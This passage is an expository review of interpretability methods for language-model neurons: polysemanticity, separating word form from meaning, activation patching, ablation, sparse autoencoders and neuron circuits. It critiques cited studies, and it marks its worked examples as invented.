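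The experiment shows that compression can turn specialized neurons into polysemantic ones in a model trained on real sentences, whereas most earlier tests used artificial features. A control in which the dense copy also had 8,192 neurons would make the result more convincing. If those neurons were polysemantic too, compression would not be the only cause. The model was also small and trained on children's stories, so its features are simpler than those of a large language model.

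### Neurons that respond to a word instead of a meaning

A neuron that fires on "bank" in passages about money and in passages about rivers appears to be polysemantic, but it may just be responding to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this might happen. They compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design, illustrated here with constructed examples:

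| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for money in both | "bank" for money, "bank" of a river |
| Different word | "bank" for money, "lender" | "bank" for money, "kitchen" |

Their sentences came from SemCor, a collection of 1960s texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They used 156 nouns and 251 verbs, each with two clearly different senses, and about ten sentences per sense on average. They ran the sentences through nine models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and compared the activations of all the MLP neurons in a layer at the chosen noun or verb.

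In all nine models, activations were most similar when both the word and its meaning were the same, and least similar when both were different. Activations were also more similar when only the word was the same than when only the meaning was. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 when only the word was the same and 0.076 when only the meaning was.

Let w be the similarity that comes from sharing a word, and m the similarity that comes from sharing a meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the two roughly add up, so their main measure is equivalent to

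(w − m) / (w + m)

The index (w − m) / (w + m) compares how much the word (w) and the meaning (m) matter. It is 1 if only the word matters and 0 if both matter equally. In GPT-2, it falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share of the total, w / (w + m), falls from about 87 percent to 65 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the word's share falls from about 96 percent to 63 percent. Meaning matters more in later layers, but still less than the word.

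Some of this gap arises because seven of the nine models read from left to right, so at "bank" in "the bank of the river" they haven't yet read "river". BERT reads in both directions, and its value in the tenth of its 12 layers was 0.23, half of GPT-2's 0.46. But BERT's value was above zero in every layer, so missing context can't be the whole explanation. The synonyms may also have contributed, because two synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing in real sentences.

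### How many neurons distinguish the senses

Ait Hou and Hwa also examined individual neurons. They called a neuron sense-selective for a word if Cohen's d between its activations for the two senses was above 2, and sense-blind if d was below 0.5 and the neuron was reasonably active. In every layer of the four smallest models, fewer than 1 percent of neurons were sense-selective. The share reached 1.8 percent in the first layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, which contradicts their general claim that it stays below 1 percent.

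These small percentages are still hard to interpret, because some neurons would pass by chance. If activations followed a bell curve and had nothing to do with the sense, about 0.03 percent of neurons would reach a d of 2 with ten sentences per sense, and about 1.3 percent would with five, the minimum in the study. The second figure is higher than the reported share in most layers, so the true number of sense-selective neurons may be even lower.

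Ait Hou and Hwa ran a separate search, without sense labels, for neurons that fired consistently for one word and less for others. In GPT-2, 67 percent of these neurons were sense-blind and only 0.1 percent were sense-selective. They present this as evidence that their result isn't circular, but it is weaker than it seems because choosing neurons that fire consistently for a word already favours those that don't distinguish its senses.

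The effect on estimates of polysemanticity looks larger when counting pairs of inputs than when counting neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa examined pairs of inputs that activated neurons a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. Among inputs containing words with several senses, about 57 percent of the pairs shared a word. When they adjusted the score to account for neurons that detect words, between 6.5 and 10.4 percent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 were no longer flagged. They call this estimate conservative, but it still leaves about nine in ten flagged neurons needing another explanation.

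They found the same pattern in sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Between 18 and 36 percent of the directions active for a word didn't distinguish its senses, and quadrupling the number of directions in GPT-2 made little difference. Their most striking example was a direction that responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, among them "foot", "church" and "win". They conclude that it represents the form of words. But it was active on 47.5 percent of all inputs, so it isn't a detector for any particular word.

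### Removing sense-selective neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether sense-selective neurons affect predictions by replacing each neuron's activation at the word in question with its average. They did this for 53 words in GPT-2, using 142 neurons per group, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well.

| Neurons replaced | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
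|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the sense-B neurons clearly made predictions worse for sense B and hardly affected sense A. The result for the sense-A neurons is much less clear. Replacing them raised perplexity on sense-A sentences by 0.55, but replacing random neurons caused a larger change, lowering it by 0.64.

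In the paper's main result, replacing sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as replacing sense-blind ones, where specificity is the difference between the effects on the two senses. This ratio uses the average specificity for the sense-A neurons (0.66) and the sense-B neurons (2.52), so most of it comes from sense B. Replacing the sense-A neurons was only about twice as specific as replacing the random neurons.

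Another test supports this conclusion. GPT-2 gave higher probability to words that fit the right sense of an ambiguous word, such as "loan" or "river" after "bank", in 73 percent of cases. Replacing sense-selective neurons lowered that share by 8 percentage points, while replacing sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1. In models with up to 345 million parameters, replacing sense-selective neurons changed the output distribution three to five times as much as replacing other neurons, compared with only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 or 13 billion.

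Ait Hou and Hwa acknowledge that these effects are all small, and base their argument mainly on the order of the four conditions. When they repeated the comparison using Wikipedia sentences, 20 nouns and three models, sharing a word again produced more overlap in every layer than sharing a meaning. Their adjusted polysemanticity score requires sense labels, which limits its use on ordinary text. They also accept that superposition exists, and that sense-blind neurons may be useful because they represent a word before the model has determined its sense.

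### What this means for "break"

This problem is especially likely to affect a state-change neuron because "break" is an obvious test verb with many senses. People break vases, records, promises, habits and news, and only the first is a clear physical change of state. Before the first layer, the model has only one vector for all these uses of a token. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the vector for "tie" was a mixture of components for clothing and competition results. An early neuron probably receives a similar mixture from the vector for "broke".

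The two-by-two design works for single neurons too. Suppose a neuron has these activations at the last word:

| Verb | Physical change of state | No physical change |
|---|---|---|
| "broke" | In the crash the windscreen broke: 4.2 | During dinner the news broke: 3.6 |
| Another verb | In the crash the windscreen shattered: 1.0 | During dinner the news travelled: 0.4 |

A researcher who compared only "the windscreen broke" with "the news travelled" would find a difference of 3.8 and might call this a state-change neuron. But 3.2 of that comes from the word "broke", and only 0.6 from the change of state. Even the 0.6 could come from the difference in topic between a crash and a dinner.

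Word order can also make a neuron look polysemantic or insensitive to word sense. If its top-activating examples include both "she broke the vase" and "she broke the news", the reason may be that the model has not yet processed the object when it reaches "broke". Passive sentences are a fairer test here too, because "the vase" or "the news" comes before the verb.

In GPT-2, changing a word's sense while keeping the word the same reduced the similarity of activations less for verbs than for nouns. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret this as a stronger effect of word form on nouns, but because the word stays the same, the comparison seems to measure the effect of meaning, which would be weaker for verbs. This may be because a verb's meaning often depends on an object that the model hasn't read yet.

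The senses of "break" are also more closely related than those in the study, which chose pairs of senses that were far apart in meaning. A neuron that fires for both broken vases and broken promises might respond to the word, or to the general idea of something no longer being whole or in force. Other verbs can help distinguish the two, because a neuron that responds to the general idea should also fire on "the vase was smashed" and "the promise was betrayed".

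### Checking for a second meaning

The most direct check is to read a random sample of the passages on which the neuron fires, at all strengths and with both signs if it is gated. If a tenth of the firings have a second meaning, a sample of 30 passages has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred does, it takes about 300 passages to reach 95 percent. Sampling several kinds of text also helps, because months are probably more common in news reports than in fairy tales.

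It is often quicker to remove the passages that the current description explains and read those that activate the neuron most strongly among the rest. For n1, a researcher could use an automatic classifier to discard passages with animate subjects. Most of the remaining passages would then involve months. The classifier will miss some passages with animate subjects, so one odd example isn't enough to establish a second meaning.

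If the unexplained passages share a word, Ait Hou and Hwa recommend testing the word's other senses and its synonyms. A neuron that fires on every sense of "break" but not on "shatter" is better described as a neuron for the word. If the passages share a meaning, new test sentences should include that meaning, both alone and together with the original property. "The dog arrived" and "October arrived" would quickly show what n1 responds to.

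Once a neuron is found to have a second meaning, other neurons can help explain it. In the three-feature example, n2 is inactive for animate subjects and active for months, so n1 and n2 together distinguish the two, although n1 alone can't. Finding such a neuron suggests that later layers could also distinguish the meanings. If no other neuron or group of neurons separates them, the original neuron more likely responds to a single broad property, which the researcher should try to name and test on new categories.

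## Testing whether the model uses the neuron

Selectivity alone doesn't establish that a model uses a neuron. To test whether it does, researchers change the neuron's activation while the model runs and measure how the output changes. As before, neurons and numbers without a named source are invented.

### Patching one neuron in a matched pair

An object is more likely after "The boy opened" than after "The door opened", and one number can summarize the difference:

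m = score of "the" − score of the full stop

Suppose m is 3.0 after "The boy opened" and −1.0 after "The door opened". At "opened", the animate-subject neuron has an activation of 4.2 in the first sentence and 0.2 in the second. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on "The door opened", replaces the neuron's 0.2 with the 4.2 from the other sentence, and lets the later layers continue from there. If m rises from −1.0 to −0.4, the recovery is

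(m_patched − m_door) / (m_boy − m_door) = (−0.4 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.15

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the model treats "The door opened" as it treats "The boy opened". A recovery of 0.15 is large for one neuron among tens of thousands.

Part of this is the neuron's direct effect, which is its output vector's own contribution to the token scores, as described earlier. If that vector's dot product with u_the − u_stop is 0.05, raising the activation by 4.0 adds 0.2 to m. The remaining 0.4 must come from later layers that respond to the neuron's output. A researcher can calculate direct effects for every neuron without changing any activations, but this method misses neurons that work mainly through later layers.

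Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used both methods to study how Gemma 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They patched whole layers and found that information about the subject reaches the end of the sentence at layer 13. They then used direct effects to identify one neuron in that layer, number 2069. This gated neuron's activation is positive after plural subjects, when it promotes "are" and "were", and negative after singular ones, when it promotes "is" and "has".

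The signal this neuron reads comes from an attention head, one of the units that move information between positions. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used English sentences to find the direction in which this head writes. Adding or subtracting that direction in Spanish sentences switched the predicted verb between singular and plural. This neuron is a good comparison for an animate-subject neuron because it responds to a property of the subject and helps to predict the verb. But they intervened on the attention head and measured only the neuron's direct effect, which doesn't establish how well the model would do without the neuron.

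### Zeroing, averaging and scaling up

Ablation removes a neuron's contribution. The simplest kind sets the activation to zero, which can be misleading if the activation is never near zero in normal use. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 30 on inanimate subjects and 31 on animate ones. Zeroing it removes a large vector that later layers receive on every sentence, so predictions get worse for both kinds of subject. A researcher who tested only sentences about animals would wrongly conclude that the neuron was crucial for animacy.

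Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the activation with its average. On a balanced contrast set the average is 30.5, so each activation changes by only 0.5, down for animate subjects and up for inanimate ones. If the model uses the neuron for animacy, the effects on the two kinds of sentence should therefore be opposite too. For the gated neuron that reaches 5.7 on "dog" and −5.7 on "vase", the average is about zero, so mean ablation and zero ablation are nearly the same.

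Scaling up multiplies the activation instead. If doubling it makes "the" more likely after "The boy opened", that supports the idea that the neuron promotes objects. Larger factors give much weaker evidence. With a direct effect of 0.05 per unit, an activation of 80 would add 4.0 to m, enough to reverse most predictions. But 80 is 19 times the neuron's value on "The boy opened", and almost any neuron whose output vector points slightly towards "the" would do the same at a high enough value. A very large vector also makes everything else in the residual stream relatively smaller after the rescaling step, which can disrupt unrelated predictions. It is safer to use values that the neuron reaches in ordinary text.

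### Neurons for who caused an event

In *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested neurons on a distinction in verb meaning. People usually continue "Gary scared Anna because" with "he", expecting the reason to lie with Gary, and "Gary feared Anna because" with "she", expecting it to lie with Anna. In a replication, human participants attributed the cause to the subject in 93 percent of responses for verbs like *scare* and 14 percent for verbs like *fear*. A state-change neuron would have to distinguish verbs in a similar way, since someone who is scared by another person arguably enters a new state, while fearing someone is already a state.

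GPT-2 XL showed the same tendency. On 32 test items, the score of the expected pronoun exceeded that of the other by 0.60 on average. Duan and colleagues had used a separate set of items to calculate each neuron's direct effect on this difference, and selected the 5 and the 50 neurons with the largest totals. They then zeroed or doubled these neurons on the test items:

| Neurons changed | Zeroed | Doubled |
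|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top 5 | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Top 50 | 0.04 | 3.47 |
| Random 5 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Random 50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Zeroing 50 of the model's roughly 300,000 neurons almost eliminated the preference. The test items were new, so the effect isn't simply a result of choosing neurons that happened to fit the first set. However, the random controls are weak because most neurons are barely active at any given token, and removing 50 random ones would hardly change anything. Neurons with activations and output vector lengths similar to the 50 chosen ones would make a fairer comparison.

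Doubling the activations also had a much larger effect than zeroing them. For the top 50 neurons, zeroing lowered the difference by 0.56 and doubling raised it by 2.87, about five times as much. A direct effect is proportional to the activation, so the two changes should be equal and opposite. One likely reason they aren't is that some of these neurons feed into others. Doubling an early neuron raises the activation of a later one, which the researcher then doubles again. The 3.47 therefore probably reflects activations well outside the normal range.

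Duan and colleagues conclude that specific neurons encode the model's grasp of causes. But they chose the neurons for their effect on the pronoun, without measuring what the neurons respond to. Some may strengthen whichever of "he" and "she" the model already favours, whatever the reason. Zeroing the top 50 neurons also reduced the standard deviation between items from 0.39 to 0.14, as one would expect if the model had lost most of its ability to choose between the pronouns. Testing sentences in which the verb is irrelevant, such as "Gary smiled because", would help settle this. If zeroing the neurons also weakens the preference for "he" there, they are better described as pronoun neurons.

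### When removing a neuron changes nothing

A neuron's removal may have no effect because other neurons do the same job. Suppose two neurons respond to animate subjects, and a later layer promotes an object if either of them fires. Removing one changes nothing, although removing both would. If the later layer instead needs both neurons to fire, removing either one is enough to lose the prediction. The two directions of patching give opposite results in these cases:

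| Change to one neuron | Later layer needs either neuron | Later layer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Animate value patched into the inanimate sentence | Full recovery | No recovery |
| Inanimate value patched into the animate sentence | No loss | Full loss |

A researcher who uses only one direction can therefore miss an important neuron. Suppose that putting the activation of 0.2 into "The boy opened" lowers m only from 3.0 to 2.8. The neuron would then account for 15 percent of the difference in one direction and 5 percent in the other, which would suggest that other neurons partly compensate for it.

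Sometimes a neuron does have little effect. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes one such neuron, number 2123 in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. It fires strongly on 11.3 percent of tokens, typically on word fragments where the model's prediction of the next token is very uncertain. Its firing reliably indicates that the layer is in a distinct mode, in which a particular group of other neurons tends to be active. Balogh compares it to a vote counter, whose removal would not change the election. Setting the neuron to zero changes the model's perplexity by less than 0.1 percent.

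Four other neurons fire almost whenever this one does, so they could be covering for it. Balogh's ablations of whole groups address this possibility:

| Neurons set to zero | Share of the layer's output in this mode | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 that nearly always fire together, including 2123 | 54% | +0.2% |
| 10 that mostly suppress wrong candidates | 23% | +1.3% |
| 5 that respond to paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |

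Even removing all five neurons in the first group barely changes perplexity on average, although they produce more than half of the layer's output in this mode. A large output is therefore poor evidence of importance. But removing the five raises perplexity by 2.4 percent on tokens where few of the layer's usual neurons are active, and lowers it by 0.4 percent where most are active. Averaging perplexity over all text could also hide the effect of removing an animate-subject neuron, since the subject's animacy makes no difference to most next words.

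Removing all 20 neurons together raises perplexity by 2.1 percent, while the increases from removing each of the three groups separately add up to 1.2 percent. Some of the groups therefore probably compensate for each other.

Balogh also re-examined "knowledge neurons", which Dai and colleagues had identified in BERT in 2022 as storing facts. Their method ranks neurons by how strongly small changes in activation affect the probability of the right answer. When Balogh applied it to the same GPT-2 layer on 20 prompts, many of the same neurons ranked near the top for nearly every fact, which would be odd if each stored a particular fact. Zeroing the 20 highest-ranked neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. These neurons mostly promote common words like "the", and removing them left more probability for the right answer. This small test of one layer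 in an old model doesn't settle where facts are stored, but it shows that a neuron with a high influence score doesn't necessarily help the model give the right answer.

In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers with an extra term that rewarded or penalized units for responding to a single class. Penalizing selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it, while rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy. Networks evidently don't need highly selective units to perform well. But this doesn't show whether an ordinary network uses the selective units it has, because the networks trained with the penalty had learned to do without them.

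### Removing agent-selective neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small models on Wikipedia text and zeroed the weights of the neurons that respond selectively to agents. They then trained the models further to answer questions about sentences, such as "Who took a walk?" for "The dog took a long walk in the park". Some agents in this data are inanimate causes, so a neuron that responds to agents is not necessarily selective for animate subjects.

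The scores below measure how much the model's answers to questions about agents overlap with the correct answers. The scores before removal were calculated from the reported changes.

| Parameters, without embeddings | Before removal | After removal | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 2.9% | 0.0% | −2.9 |
| 3.2 million | 13.4% | 11.5% | −1.9 |
| 18.9 million | 12.5% | 14.4% | +1.9 |
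| 56.7 million | 9.6% | 24.0% | +14.4 |

Griffiths and Musolesi interpret this as a reorganization as models grow, in which small models depend on their agent neurons, while in larger models these neurons interfere with the task. The data are too limited to support that. Each figure comes from a single training run, and all the scores are very low. The same four models scored between 45 and 66 percent on the full question set after ordinary training. The agent scores also match whole numbers of correct answers out of 104. If they were calculated from 104 questions, the first three changes are two or three answers each, and only the last, at 15 answers, is large.

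Training the models after the removal also changes what the experiment measures. The remaining neurons can learn to take over, so a model that originally relied on its agent neurons might perform just as well without them. A drop in performance would show that the neurons help the model learn the task, but not that the finished model uses them. An improvement is even harder to interpret, because the neurons may have been interfering or one training run may have gone better than another by chance. Several runs with random neurons removed would help to distinguish these explanations.

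A second set of experiments avoids most of these problems. Griffiths and Musolesi took finished GPT-2 and Pythia models, trained only a small output layer to answer the questions, and then zeroed the agent neurons without further training. They repeated this five times per model and included random neurons as a control:

| Model | Agent neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124 million) | −9.4 | +0.1 |
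| GPT-2 medium (355 million) | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia (70 million) | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| Pythia (160 million) | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Pythia (410 million) | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The agent neurons clearly matter in the smallest model of each family, but their effect fades in larger models. The +0.5 in the largest Pythia model isn't good evidence of a reversal, because its standard deviation is 1.5. The claim that agent neurons become harmful therefore depends on the weaker experiment.

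The weaker effect in larger models is consistent with those models spreading the work over more neurons. Removing the sense-selective neurons described in the previous section also had less effect in larger models. But the search selected at most 20 neurons per layer regardless of the layer's width, so it covered a smaller share of each layer in the larger models. Neurons selective for expressions of time showed the opposite trend in GPT-2, where zeroing them lowered the score by 0.5 points in the small model and 3.9 in the medium one. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model relies on selective neurons.

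High selectivity didn't guarantee a large effect in the first experiment either. In the model with 3.2 million parameters, one agent neuron's average activation on agents was about 41 times its average across all roles, but removing all the agent-selective neurons lowered the score by only 1.9 points. The ratio can exceed the number of roles only because negative activations cancel positive ones in the overall average.

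### Animacy traced through whole layers

The most detailed causal study of animacy is by Punzo and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B for the parts that predict whether a person or a thing comes next. Their passive pairs have the form "The bridge was inspected by the", which should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should be followed by a word like "storm".

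Many nouns could follow each sentence, so the measure is the average score of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average score of about as many nouns for inanimate things. A model passes a pair if this difference is positive for the first sentence and negative for the second. The models passed between 45 and 50 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The rest of the study uses only the pairs that a model passed, so it explains how these models succeed but not why they fail on half of the pairs.

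Punzo and colleagues treat each model as a network of attention heads and whole MLP layers connected by edges, which carry the output of one part to the input of another. Patching each edge would take too long, so they estimate its effect from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which m changes for a tiny change in an activation. For the neuron in the "opened" example, a gradient of 0.15 in the "door" sentence predicts a change of 4.0 × 0.15 = 0.6, which matches the result of the actual patch. In the "boy" sentence, the gradient might be only 0.05. Because the gradient can differ this much, the method averages it at several points between the two sentences.

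They then ranked the connections and patched the highest-ranked ones together, from the "inspected" sentence into the "flooded" one. They measured success with the recovery formula given earlier, which they call faithfulness, and looked for the smallest set that reached 85 percent. Qwen needed 1.74 percent of its connections, and the other models needed between 7 and 13 percent. Qwen's set is smaller only as a proportion, since it contains 12,017 connections, more than twice Gemma's 4,992. Random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing.

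MLP layers were more important than attention heads in all four models, and the first MLP layer ranked highest or tied for highest. But this layer adds little directly to the final scores. The vectors for the two kinds of verb already differ before it, and the later MLP layers account for most of the increase in the scores of people or things. Punzo and colleagues therefore suggest that the first layer prepares information about the verb for the later ones. In Llama, attention seems to carry this information forward in two steps, from the verb to "by" and from "by" to "the".

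They also tested whether the models depend on these connections. For the 20 highest-ranked ones, they replaced the values from the "inspected" sentence with those from the "flooded" sentence. Faithfulness fell below 6 percent in every model, while replacing the other sets of 20 never lowered it below 58 percent. With the 20 highest-ranked connections removed, a new search found no set that recovered more than 6 percent.

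These results may have a simpler explanation than a lack of redundancy. The two sentences differ only in the verb, and one of the highest-ranked connections carries the words into the first MLP layer. Giving that layer "flooded" instead of "inspected" removes most of the difference before any later layer can use it. No backup could then recover the prediction, even if several later groups of neurons normally do the same job. Punzo and colleagues say their test doesn't rule out every form of redundancy.

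They next tried the same connections on different material. In one test they used sentences from BLiMP, such as "Amanda was respected by some". In another they kept their own sentences but scored names of people against names of places, organizations and other things. A third test changed both. The table shows how often the original connections produced the right preference:

| Model | BLiMP sentences, common nouns | Original sentences, names | BLiMP sentences, names |
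|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% | 69% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% |

The complete models scored at least 84 percent in every test, so the failures come from the selected connections. The middle column is the most informative because it includes both sentences that call for people and sentences that call for things. The BLiMP sentences all call for people, so a set of connections would score 100 percent on them if it always favoured people and zero if it always favoured things. GPT-2's scores of 95 and 5 percent may partly reflect such biases.

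The choice of verbs also limits the conclusions. The original 20,000 pairs combine at most 100 verbs that suit a person with 100 that suit an inanimate cause, and the same verbs could appear in both the search and the evaluation. The connections might therefore carry learned facts about particular verbs more than a general idea of animacy. All the animate nouns refer to people and follow "by", so they name agents and never subjects. The results don't show that the models treat dogs and people alike, or that they use a subject's animacy to predict its verb.

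Animacy also affects which grammatical structure a model favours. *Beyond Binary Animacy* (Li, Cong and Francis, 2025) examined this in relative clauses, where a writer can choose between "the boy that the dog chased" and "the boy that was chased by the dog". According to Punzo and colleagues, the same three researchers have since identified attention heads in GPT-2 small through which animacy influences the choice between active and passive. This leaves open what the MLP neurons do with animacy information once attention has moved it to later words.

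### From a layer to a neuron

An important MLP layer's effect could come from one neuron or from thousands. Neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other, so a researcher can patch them one at a time, which takes 3,072 patches per layer in GPT-2 small. A quicker method is to estimate all the effects from gradients, as Punzo and colleagues did for connections, and then patch only the most promising neurons.

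For the animate-subject neuron, the test should use pairs like "The boy opened" and "The door opened", with nouns and verbs that weren't used to find it. Patching should work in both directions, or the researcher should be able to explain why it doesn't. The neuron should also have little effect where animacy is irrelevant. If replacing its activation with the average lowers the score of "York" after "New" as much as it lowers m after "The boy opened", the neuron affects prediction in general.

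The effects of single neurons may not add up to the effect of the layer. Suppose patching a whole layer recovers 50 percent of the difference, but no single neuron recovers more than 1 percent. The researcher can then patch the highest-ranked neurons together, in larger and larger groups. If ten neurons recover 45 percent, the model relies on a small group, but if it takes a thousand, even the most selective neuron contributes little to the prediction.

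## Choosing between single neurons, groups of neurons and learned directions

A neuron can separate animate from inanimate subjects, affect the model's predictions, and still fire on the names of months. A researcher who finds such a neuron has several options:

| Option | Extra work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the single neuron | None | It still responds to months |
| Combine several neurons | Choosing the neurons and their weights | The group becomes too large to understand |
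| Learn a new direction | Training a second network on the model's activations | The direction reflects the second network more than the model |
| Use a model trained to be sparse | Training a new language model | Its neurons may not resemble those of the original model |

As before, neurons and numbers without a named source are invented.

Combining neurons can separate some features that a single neuron mixes, but not all. In the earlier example, n1 fires for animate subjects and months, and n2 fires for state changes and months. The difference n1 − n2 is 1 for an animate subject and 0 for a month, so it separates the two where n1 alone does not. But it is also 0 when an animate subject and a state change occur together, as in "the boy broke the vase". No method that uses only these two neurons can distinguish that sentence from a month, because both neurons have the same activations for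 each.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained several on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that time. For a vector of activations x, unit i of the autoencoder has the value

f_i = ReLU(w_enc,i · x + b_i)

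and the autoencoder's reconstruction of x is

x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is the unit's learned direction and c is a fixed offset. Training minimizes the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total length of the directions used, and λ sets its weight. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest values at each token.

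An autoencoder trained on n1 and n2 could learn the directions (1, 0) for animate subjects, (0, 1) for state changes and (1, 1) for months. It could then reconstruct a month's activations of 1 and 1 from the month direction alone or from the other two together. The month direction has length 1.41, while the other two have a total length of 2, so the penalty is lower for the month direction. The animate-subject direction therefore stays inactive on months, unlike n1. An animate subject with a state change also produces activations of 1 and 1, so the autoencoder still represents it as a month.

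A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It reads the input x of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output y:

ŷ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training a transcoder minimizes ‖y − ŷ‖², the squared error between the layer's output y and the transcoder's output ŷ, while keeping only a few units active. Like a neuron, each unit reads from one direction and writes to another, so the transcoder acts as a wider, sparser copy of the layer.

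Neuronpedia, a website for browsing learned directions, lists one labeled "references to animals and their various species". It comes from an autoencoder with 32,768 directions, trained on the output of the third MLP layer in Pythia 70M, and is active on 0.36 percent of tokens. The autoencoder, not the model, computes the direction's value, using all 512 entries of the layer's output. The largest entry makes up only 0.9 percent of the direction's total weight, about as much as expected for a random direction. The site calls these entries neurons, but each is a sum over all the layer's MLP neurons. An animal neuron can be removed by setting one activation to zero, whereas removing this direction means subtracting the direction multiplied by its value (f_i d_i) from the layer's output.

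A language model wrote the label, and the site shows no passages that activate the direction, so a reader can't check the label there. The tokens the direction promotes most include "fate", "Freud" and "hepatitis". Even if the label is right, a direction for references to animals should also be active on "the ball hit the dog", so testing it would require the same contrast sets as testing a neuron.

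Templeton and colleagues give some evidence that learned directions are purer than neurons. Automated descriptions fitted 100 random directions significantly better than 100 random neurons. The directions also mostly did not duplicate existing neurons, since 82 percent of those they checked had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

### Small circuits made of neurons

If learned directions are purer than neurons, a model's behaviour might depend on fewer of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used pairs of sentences whose subjects differ in number, like "The parents" and "The parent", and measured the score of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. In harder pairs, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries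 near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 others.

A circuit here is a set of neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, Arora and colleagues replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average and applied Punzo and colleagues' recovery formula. A faithfulness of 0 means that m is the same as when all activations are replaced, and 1 means that it matches the full model. They also replaced only the activations in the circuit and applied the same formula. They call this second score completeness, although lower is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

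Their ranking method, RelP, estimates each neuron's effect on m from a gradient. It holds the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the curved part of Swish fixed at their values for the current sentence. A gated neuron is then a product of two linear factors, and a gradient would count its activation once for each factor. For the neuron with an activation of 5.7 in the first section, the total would be 11.4, so RelP halves it. The calculation takes one backward pass, compared with 10 for the method they tested it against, which averages the gradient at several points. They made these changes only for the ranking, and tested the circuits in the original model.

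The abstract gives the circuit's size as around 100 neurons, while the detailed results report near-perfect scores with about 200. A six-token sentence has about 2.75 million neurons to choose from, counting each neuron separately at each token. Sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs did about equally well with circuits of the same size. Earlier studies had found that neurons did much worse, partly because those studies counted the entries of the MLP output vector as neurons. Circuits built from those entries were about 100 times larger.

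This is a strong case for trying neurons first, since they require no second network. But it doesn't show that each neuron responds to only one thing. A neuron that also responds to months could belong to the agreement circuit without any of the test sentences revealing that response. Arora and colleagues also used existing autoencoders and left transcoders out of this comparison, so better-trained directions might still give smaller circuits.

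A single neuron also had a large effect. In most of 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", scaling neuron 8079 in layer 23 to between zero and twice its usual activation could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

### Neurons for plurals and for "it"

Arora and colleagues examined the main neurons in a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires positively on plural nouns in several languages. Three others have different meanings for each sign:

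| Neuron | Positive activations | Negative activations |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, no. 12056 | Plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese | Plural subjects in English, such as "they" |
| Layer 30, no. 11158 | English "it" for inanimate things | Russian nouns and pronouns, including words for "who" and "person" |
| Layer 30, no. 13476 | The end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" | Plural nouns and verbs in other languages |

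The automatic description of the layer 19 neuron's negative side mentions "direct references to objects or concepts". Arora and colleagues recognized the plural subjects only by reading the activating passages. The automatic descriptions are also for neurons in the chat version of Llama, while the circuit is from the base version.

The "it" neuron has the highest score in the circuit, at the noun just before the verb. Because the sentence pairs differ only in number, the score measures how much the neuron contributes to the model's choice between "has" and "have", not whether it detects inanimate subjects. Its negative examples include a Russian word for "person", but that contrast might reflect language rather than animacy. Comparing "it", "he" and "she" in matched English sentences would test whether animacy matters. If the neuron fires on all three, it responds to singular pronouns. If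 it fires only on "it", the next test should use full nouns, such as "the vase" and "the nurse", because the neuron may be responding to the word "it" rather than to inanimate subjects in general.

### Groups of neurons that fire together

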